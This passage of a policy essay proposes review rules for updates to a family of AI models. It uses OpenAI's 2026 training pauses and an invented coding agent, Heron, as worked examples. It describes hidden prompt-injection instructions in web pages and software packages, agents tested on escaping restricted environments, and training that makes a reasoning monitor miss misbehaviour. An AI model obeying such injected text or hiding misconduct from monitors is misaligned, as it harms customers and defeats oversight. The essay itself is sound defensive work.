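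But this is an argument for an orderly transition, which the Maryland court had already provided once. *Endangered Species Committee Exempts Oil and Gas Activities in the Gulf*, a commentary from Harvard's environmental law programme, reports that Hegseth acknowledged no halt was under way. He wanted "to eliminate the threat of vacatur", the risk that a court would strike the opinion down. *Gulf Environmental Groups Sue Trump Administration*, by lawyers at Earthjustice, which represents some of the challengers, adds that the Act had not led officials to refuse any oil or gas permits. The emergency rule could also have covered a genuine security crisis while still requiring a review afterwards.

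The exemption quickly ended the dispute over the evidence. Bloomberg Law's *Judge Drops Order to Redo Whale Study After ‘God Squad’ Action* (2026) reported that Judge Cain withdrew his order for a revised opinion on April 29. On June 25, the Maryland court dismissed the environmental groups' case as moot because a ruling would no longer have any practical effect. NMFS therefore no longer has to correct its whale estimate in either direction.

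People also disagree about which protections remain. The committee ordered operators to keep the existing measures, but Harvard EELP finds it unclear how anyone could enforce them under the Act, and Noe and colleagues think they are no longer enforceable. According to *What ‘God Squad’ exemption?* (Stevenson, 2026), NMFS insisted in April that federal rules still protected the Gulf's endangered species. A separate law, the Marine Mammal Protection Act, still applies to the whales and has no similar exemption.

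Stevenson (2026) reported in *Another green group steps into ‘God Squad’ fight* that environmental groups had filed five lawsuits against the exemption by mid-April. Much of the dispute so far has been about where they should have filed them. The U.S. government argues in *Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff’s Amended Complaint* (2026) that only federal appeals courts can hear such a challenge. In October, Jones (2026) still described the questions about the exemption as unresolved in *Gulf Energy Development Ruling Raises Risks*. Noe and colleagues warn that if a court eventually strikes down the exemption, the Act's requirements could return and affect decisions companies have already made.

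No contract or company policy can stop a government from removing a legal duty in this way, but a family approval can limit the damage. If an official orders a lab to keep a model running, the lab should still have to count incidents, run its tests and send the results to the reviewer. The order would then override the consequences of reopening the case, but the lab would keep collecting evidence. The lab could also write its most important safeguards into customer contracts, which would remain binding for the same reason that the marine mammal law still protects the whales.

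### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI has twice had to decide what could continue while it fixed a safety problem. After the Hugging Face incident in July, it stopped its frontier models from running in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how staff then examined each kind of work separately. Some work resumed quickly under tighter controls, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment research to more secure systems first. The largest planned training run was still on hold in mid-August.

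During OpenAI's two-week pause in training, smaller training runs, evaluations and work on products for customers continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI admitted that the changes caused great cost and delay. A total stop would presumably have cost more, and staff could not have tested whether the new safeguards worked.

In September, one of OpenAI's research models gained limited internet access through a configuration error, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. During the pause, it tightened security and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, as Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported. The agents found flaws that OpenAI had not known about. OpenAI fixed them and resumed training on October 1 without internet access.

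This pause also covered evaluation, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Pausing evaluation can be sensible when the tests are dangerous, but a lab can't complete a review without testing the model. A family approval should let evaluation continue in a secure environment or restart before other work does.

OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). This is a better condition than a fixed number of days because it depends on the safeguards. But OpenAI decided for itself when it was confident. It had stopped costly work twice in three months, which suggests it took the condition seriously. Under a family approval, the reviewer would have to agree before the case could close,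 and would need a list of the required safeguards at the start of the pause.

Both pauses mainly concerned training and internal use, and neither resulted from reopening a family approval. They are better evidence that a lab can stop some activities while continuing others than that it can withdraw a product customers depend on.

### Choices for a model family

The lab and its reviewer should agree on the interim measures before they need them. A few are possible, and they can be combined.

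| Measure | When it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze new updates | The lab has lost confidence in a test or claim that later updates would rely on | Does nothing about failures in the version already in use |
| Keep serving the last approved version | Failures are mild, or the doubt concerns only an update that has not shipped | Users bear the risk if the doubt turns out to be justified |
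| Narrow access | The problem involves a particular tool, task or group of users | Some customers lose a feature they need |
| Roll back | A recent update caused the problem and an older version is ready | The older version may have problems of its own |
| Allow a safety patch | The failure is specific and urgent | The patch is itself an update and may do harm |

A freeze should be the default, but it doesn't have to cover every update. If the lab has a table that links each claim in the safety case to its evidence, it can freeze only the updates that depend on the claim in doubt. Under a full freeze, a lab that ships weekly would hold back about four updates during a 30-day review. Staff would then have more reason to avoid declaring a trigger, for example by calling the ninth deletion a user error.

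Narrowing access often reduces the harm with the least disruption. The coding agent could keep writing code but need a person's confirmation before it deletes anything. If the virology fine-tune turned out to help novices, the lab could limit it to the vetted drug companies it was built for and give everyone else the earlier model. Labs already restrict access for safety reasons. Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic were releasing models to selected partners first.

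If the possible harm is severe and none of these measures would contain it, the lab has to switch the model off. If there is credible evidence that the model is helping users with pathogens, the lab should switch it off without waiting for the review to confirm the evidence. Switching it off would be excessive for a modest rise in flattery.

Any measures the lab uses need an end date. The old approval could lapse 30 days after the case reopens unless the reviewer has closed the case or extended the period once, with published reasons. If it lapsed, the lab would have to withdraw the affected version or limit it to uses that do not depend on the doubtful claim. This follows the Maryland court, which allowed time for a replacement and made clear when the old approval would end. The reviewer needs enough staff to meet the deadline, so that the lab does not lose approval because of the reviewer's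 delay.

### When rolling back is risky

Returning to an earlier version can make matters worse, even though it seems like the safest choice because somebody has already approved it. It worked for GPT-4o, where the problem began with a recent update and the previous version was still available.

Rolling back to the approved baseline could increase harm, because the older version may lack protection against newer attacks. Suppose the current coding agent deletes customer data three times a month, while the baseline did so 1.3 times. If a jailbreak published last month would cause five more deletions a month in the baseline but doesn't work on the current version, rolling back would roughly double the deletions, to 6.3 a month. The lab could add the newer protection to the older model, but nobody would have tested that combination.

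Restoring only the old version's weights could create a configuration that has never been in use, because the lab may since have added tools, rewritten the system prompt and adjusted the monitor to suit the newer model. The lab should therefore archive the old version's complete configuration and run its main tests on it every month, with current jailbreaks. It should also practise switching back to it, because an agent that changes models halfway through moving a customer's database could leave the job in a worse state than either model would have alone.

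A rollback can't help if the older version shares the fault. If test questions leaked into the lab's training data, for instance, the baseline's good score may be as unreliable as the update's. The same applies if both versions detected that they were being tested. In those cases the lab should narrow access to whichever version has better evidence from real use, and run new tests on both.

The lab should keep the withdrawn version and its logs securely. Investigators will need them to find the cause, and deleting them would be an irreversible step of the kind section 402.09 forbids.

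### Safety patches during a freeze

A freeze without exceptions would stop the lab from fixing the problem that caused it. The wildlife rule for emergencies suggests a way around this, in which the lab can act first but still owes the reviewer a full account. The approval could allow a patch during a freeze on these terms:

- The patch addresses a named failure that is causing harm or is likely to do so before a normal review could finish.
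- The lab runs a short set of tests first, covering the named failure and the most dangerous capabilities.
- The lab tells the reviewer the same day and supplies the full evidence within ten working days.
- The patch lapses if the evidence doesn't arrive or the reviewer rejects it.

The last term only works if the lab can remove the patch without bringing the original danger back, so the lab should prepare a fallback, such as disabling the affected tool. It should also prefer changes that are easy to undo. A lab can usually add or remove a new filter or a system prompt edit, like OpenAI's overnight edit for GPT-4o, within hours. Retraining takes longer and is more likely to alter behaviour unrelated to the failure.

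Some patches hide a problem instead of fixing it. If the lab penalised its agent for writing about deletions in its reasoning, the agent might delete just as much data and mention it less. Google's accidental penalty on a model's written reasoning during training, described earlier, had a similar effect on shortcuts. The reviewer should refuse any emergency patch that trains the model against the signal the monitor depends on, even if alarms fall immediately.

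## A worked example: one model family and six updates

This example uses an invented model family, Heron, and invented numbers. The limits are not recommendations, because suitable ones depend on how much harm a failure could do and how well the lab can measure it. Heron is a coding agent that also answers general questions. An imaginary lab runs it on its own servers for business customers, ships an update most weeks, and wants one approval to cover six months of updates.

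The safety case makes four claims about the approved baseline, version 1.0.

| Claim | Test | Baseline result | Limit for an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill: Heron can't guide a novice through making a pathogen | 200 laboratory tasks | 44 completed | At most 60 completed |
| Refusal: it rarely gives useful help with crimes such as fraud | 10,000 requests using current jailbreaks | 2.0% get useful help | Less than 1 point worse |
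| Conduct: it rarely acts without the customer's permission | 10,000 agent tasks | 1.0% include an unauthorised action | Less than 0.5 points worse |
| Monitoring: a monitor that reads its written reasoning catches most misbehaviour | 2,000 planted cases | 95% caught | Less than 2 points worse |

### The clauses

| Clause | Text | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | The approval covers Heron's weights, system prompt, tools, filters and monitor, as used on the lab's servers by business customers and the lab's own staff. | It stops the lab from stretching the approval to uses nobody reviewed. |
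| 2. Baseline | The lab keeps version 1.0 in working order, with its complete configuration. | It gives every update the same standard to meet. |
| 3. Excluded changes | A new reward signal, training data on a hazardous subject, a tool that reaches outside the customer's systems, a replaced safeguard or published weights needs its own review. | It catches changes whose dangers the existing tests may not measure. |
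| 4. Per-update test | The lab runs the update and the baseline on the same fresh tests. The update ships only if it is within all four limits, at 95% confidence for the three rates. The lab reports failed attempts. | It stops a series of small declines from adding up. |
| 5. Incident limit | The lab investigates at seven confirmed unauthorised actions in any 90 days and reopens the case at nine. | It catches failures that the tests missed. |
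| 6. New information | The case reopens if credible evidence from any source suggests that a claim is false or has lost its support. | It covers models that have not changed. |
| 7. New hazard | If the reviewer adds a hazard, the lab tests the version in use for it within ten working days, and every later update before release. | It stops an old list of hazards from limiting what the lab looks for. |
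| 8. Missed monitoring | If the monthly incident report is five working days late, updates stop. At 15 days the approval lapses. | It removes any advantage in not looking. |
| 9. Expiry | The approval ends after six months. Versions in use need a new approval within two more months or must be withdrawn. | It forces the lab to renew evidence even when nothing seems wrong. |
| 10. Decisions | The reviewer decides within two working days whether to reopen and how much, and only the reviewer can close the case. The approval lapses after 30 days unless the reviewer extends it once. | It prevents both silence and an endless review. |
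| 11. Urgent patches | The lab may ship a reversible patch for a named failure after short tests, if it tells the reviewer that day and supplies full evidence within ten working days. | It lets the lab fix a problem while other updates are frozen. |

Under clause 10, the reviewer starts with the claim in doubt. The review widens to the whole case if that claim proves false and other claims relied on it, or if a change affects several claims at once. A partial review is quicker, but it can miss an undocumented connection between claims.

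The 30 days leave just enough time for proper tests, since the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's Code of Practice, describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks. Clause 6 should be as broad as the chapter's list of reasons to update a Model Report, which includes near misses, incidents involving a similar model, and better evaluation methods.

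Clause 8 takes effect automatically. OpenAI's training guidelines have a similar rule. According to 卜, a training run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority safety alert in time.

The scope leaves out Heron Mini, a smaller model that the lab trains separately. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI, explains that once a company has shown its largest model is safe, it has very little left to do for related smaller models with similar safeguards. This is reasonable for the skill claim, since a smaller model can usually do less. But a smaller model could easily refuse less often or take more unauthorised actions, so Heron Mini would need its own baseline for the other claims.

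During the six months the reviewer makes these decisions:

| Update | Deciding clause | What needs re-evaluation | What users keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed optimisation | 4 | Nothing beyond the standard tests | A faster build, after an earlier one fails |
| Fine-tune for longer jobs | 4 | The conduct claim, if the lab still wants the update | Version 1.3 |
| Internet access | 3 | The whole case, for the version with the new tool | Version 1.3, without the tool |
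| Shorter reasoning | 4 | The monitoring claim, if the lab still wants the update | Version 1.3, with its longer reasoning |
| Outside paper on a dangerous skill | 6 | The skill claim, then the whole case | Version 1.3, with laboratory help only for vetted customers |
| Urgent safety patch | 11 | The conduct claim | Version 1.3 with the patch |

### A faster build

The lab wants to make Heron cheaper to run by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. This method, called quantization, rounds the weights without any further training. Engineers often check only that the compressed model is still about as capable as the original.

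That check can miss large drops in refusals. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested 11 builds made with two common 4-bit methods. Seven kept their quality scores, but their refusal rates on harmful requests fell by about 12 to 68 percentage points. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) found smaller changes, in both directions. One 4-bit model's rate of complying with jailbreaks was 10 points lower than the original's. Another was 6 points more likely to continue a harmful reply once someone had written its first few words. A different 4-bit format changed neither model noticeably, so the number of bits doesn't predict the effect.

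These models had at most about seven billion parameters. A larger model might tolerate rounding better, but the only way to find out is to test the particular build.

Heron's first 4-bit build gives useful help in 310 of 10,000 refusal tests, against 200 for the baseline. The upper bound on the increase is 1.47 points, so the lab can't ship the build under clause 4. The lab tries another rounding method and runs fresh tests. The second build gives useful help in 214 cases, so the upper bound falls to 0.47 points, and it also passes the other tests. The lab ships it as version 1.1 and reports both attempts.

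The reviewer also reads some of the requests that the baseline refused and the new build answered, because an average can hide many of these. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026), which examines compression of a model's working memory, one model's refusal rate fell only from 35.6% to 33.4% at 4 bits, yet it complied with 20% of the requests it had refused before compression. The number of changed answers is not enough to reject a build, though. Kaya found that the judged result changed for 3% to 10% of prompts even in 8-bit copies, whose overall rates did not shift significantly. The reviewer should therefore look for a new kind of failure among the changed answers.

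### A fine-tune that is worse than the baseline

By March customers are using version 1.3, which took unauthorised actions in 118 of 10,000 conduct tests, compared with 100 for the baseline. Customers complain that Heron asks too many questions, so the lab fine-tunes it on examples of long jobs that an agent finished without interruption. The data contain nothing hazardous, and clause 3 doesn't apply.

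The new version takes unauthorised actions in 140 tests. The upper bound on the increase is 0.48 points over version 1.3, just inside the limit, but 0.65 points over the approved baseline, so the update cannot go ahead under clause 4. The baseline has 100 failures, so an update can have at most 125 and still pass.

The lab can either remove the examples in which the agent should have asked first and test again, or argue that customers would accept more unauthorised actions in return for fewer interruptions and ask the reviewer to reconsider the conduct claim. The second option may be reasonable, but the lab would be requesting a different approval.

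### Internet access

In April the lab adds a web browser to Heron. The agent passes all four tests with the browser. It takes unauthorised actions in 103 of the 10,000 conduct tasks and completes 58 of the 200 laboratory tasks, compared with 46 without it.

Clause 3 still requires a separate review, and the lab's extra tests show why. In 1,000 new tasks, web pages contain hidden instructions telling the agent to do something the customer didn't ask for. The agent obeys in 62 of them. Version 1.0 had no browser, so there is no baseline, and the lab can't use a margin to decide whether 62 is acceptable.

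The browser affects at least three claims. Unauthorised actions can now harm people who are not customers. The skill score is only two tasks below the ceiling. None of the monitor's planted cases involves a web page, so its 95% catch rate may not apply to browsing. The reviewer therefore needs a whole new case for the version with the browser. The existing approval continues for version 1.3, because nothing about that version is in doubt.

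The European Commission also lists access to additional tools as a reason to redo a risk assessment. If customers mainly want Heron to read software manuals, the lab could propose a tool that opens only sites on a fixed list. This tool would still need a review, but the review would be much shorter.

### Shorter written reasoning

Heron's reasoning is expensive to produce, so in May the lab retrains the model on its own shortest correct solutions, a method the safety case already describes. The cost per task falls by a third, and the conduct score seems to improve, from 118 unauthorised actions to 88.

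The monitor now catches only 1,640 of the 2,000 planted cases, or 82%. The share it misses has risen from 5% to 18%, far beyond the two-point limit, so clause 4 stops the update. The better conduct score is also doubtful, because the graders partly use the reasoning to recognise unauthorised actions. The update would have weakened clause 5 as well, because with the less effective monitor, real incidents could rise by about 16% without any increase in the number detected.

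The lab may be able to repair this. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) explains that training for short reasoning can discard information a monitor needs, and reports that further training substantially restored it in models damaged this way. The method focuses on the least informative reasoning.

But a model trained to satisfy one monitor may learn what that monitor detects. The lab should test the repaired version with planted cases and a second monitor that it did not use in training. If both monitors catch about 95% of the planted cases, the update can ship under clause 4. The reviewer doesn't need to reopen the other claims unless the graders also misjudge the conduct test.

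### A new way to draw out an old skill

In June an outside group publishes a prompting method that makes several companies' models much better at laboratory tasks. Heron hasn't changed, so the per-update test doesn't apply, but clause 6 does. The reviewer reopens the skill claim on the second working day, before anyone knows whether the method works on Heron.

Five days later, the lab finds that with the new method, version 1.3 completes 74 of the 200 tasks instead of 46, and the baseline completes 71 instead of 44. Both are above the ceiling of 60, so the skill claim is false and was already false when the reviewer approved it.

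The reviewer then widens the review to the whole safety case. A monitor that misses 5% of misbehaviour was acceptable partly because Heron couldn't help much with a pathogen. Now the refusals, filters and monitor have to prevent harm that the safety case had treated as beyond the model's ability. The reviewer freezes all ordinary updates, since each relies on a comparison with a baseline that is no longer acceptable.

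Rolling back would not help, because version 1.0 has the same skill. The lab instead limits laboratory help to vetted customers and adds a filter for everyone else. The filter blocks all 74 successful conversations and all 300 reworded versions of them. With no failures in 300 attempts, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, so the filter is only a temporary measure. If the filter had failed, the lab would have had to switch Heron off.

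OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, describes a similar change of mind. After gathering more evidence and running more evaluations, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the critical threshold for cyberattacks, which it had earlier considered only a possibility.

The EU Code would allow much more time in a related situation. If a reference model is no longer considered safe, a company has six months to find another or to fully assess the models that relied on it. Heron's entire approval lasts six months, so customers could keep using a model for that long after its main safety argument had failed.

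### An urgent patch during the freeze

Ten days into the review, attackers begin hiding instructions in free software packages. When Heron installs one, it deletes the customer's test database. Three customers lose data over a weekend, which raises the 90-day count from four to seven and starts an investigation under clause 5.

The lab writes a filter that removes the hidden instructions. In a short test, the attack works in 290 of 500 attempts without the filter and in six with it. Refusals and laboratory skill stay about the same. The lab ships the patch on Monday under clause 11 and tells the reviewer that afternoon. As a fallback, it prepares a setting that makes Heron ask a person before deleting anything.

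The full results arrive on the eighth working day. The patched version takes unauthorised actions in 107 of 10,000 conduct tests, and the upper bound on the increase from the baseline is 0.31 percentage points. The monitor catches 94.8% of planted cases. The filter interrupts 1.5% of harmless jobs, which is inconvenient but doesn't affect any claim. The reviewer accepts the patch.

The conduct claim still needs attention because the original tests contained no attacks of this kind. The reviewer adds such attacks to the test set and has the lab run the baseline on them too. The whole case is already open, so this happens within the existing review. The patch does not address the laboratory skill, so the access limits and the freeze remain.

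### A harmless update stopped and a harmful one let through

Suppose the lab corrects the date format in Heron's system prompt. The edit has no effect on safety, but by chance the monitor catches 1,882 planted cases in the new version and 1,900 in the baseline. The upper bound on the decline is 2.08 points, slightly over the limit, so clause 4 stops the edit.

Clause 4 would stop harmless updates fairly often. An update that changes nothing has about a 10% chance of failing the monitoring test and a 3% chance of failing the conduct test. If the tests are independent, the clause would stop about 13% of harmless updates, or three or four of the 26 that a weekly schedule would produce in six months. A looser margin would reduce that number but would also let more harmful updates through. Increasing the monitoring test from 2,000 planted cases to 8,000 would avoid this tradeoff. The test would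 then almost never stop a harmless update, but somebody would have to write and check the extra cases.

A quick screen could reduce that work by identifying which updates need the full tests. Kadadekar designed one that measures changes in how a model words its refusals. It flagged 22 of 45 compressed builds for safety testing, including all ten that had lost many refusals but kept roughly the same quality. But Kadadekar tuned the screen on those same builds, and with only ten dangerous examples, its true detection rate could be as low as 72%. A simpler screen based on the refusal rate found eight of the ten. For Heron, missing a dangerous update could be much worse than running an unnecessary test, so the lab could use such a screen to decide which updates to test first, but not which to skip.

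The draft also lets through a harmful update. Suppose a later version of Heron cuts unauthorised actions to 0.4%, customers use it for two months, and the next update raises the rate to 1.2%. Customers would then have three times as many unauthorised actions, but the update passes because the upper bound on the increase from the baseline is only 0.44 points. The incident limit would probably not catch it either. If the baseline rate leads to four incidents in 90 days, a rate of 1.2% leads to about 4.8, and the chance of reaching nine in that period is 6%.

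Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated this problem for diagnostic software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. The proposed versions improved for 15 rounds, then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. A policy that compared each version only with the first one did about as badly as approving everything, because after the initial 15 rounds almost any later version could beat the first.

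The reviewer could revise clause 4 so that an update must pass against the approved baseline and against every version that customers have used for at least 30 days. The harmful update would then fail, because its upper bound against the version with a 0.4% failure rate is 1.01 points. Feng and colleagues tested stricter policies that also compare each proposal with all previously approved versions. In their simulations, these policies controlled the decline without rejecting many more good updates.

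The drawback could be larger for Heron. An update with a failure rate of 0.8% would be safer than the version the reviewer originally approved, but it would now fail because the upper bound on its increase from 0.4% is 0.58 points. The extra comparisons would also cause more of the harmless updates to fail by chance. The 30-day condition at least lets the lab try a temporary safety improvement without holding later versions to the same standard.

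The revised clause also requires more testing. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) warns that existing methods for controlling errors over many tests work only if the data distribution stays the same. Heron's customers and attackers will change, so the lab can't reuse old versions' scores. It has to keep those versions running and test each on another 10,000 agent tasks whenever it wants to ship an update.
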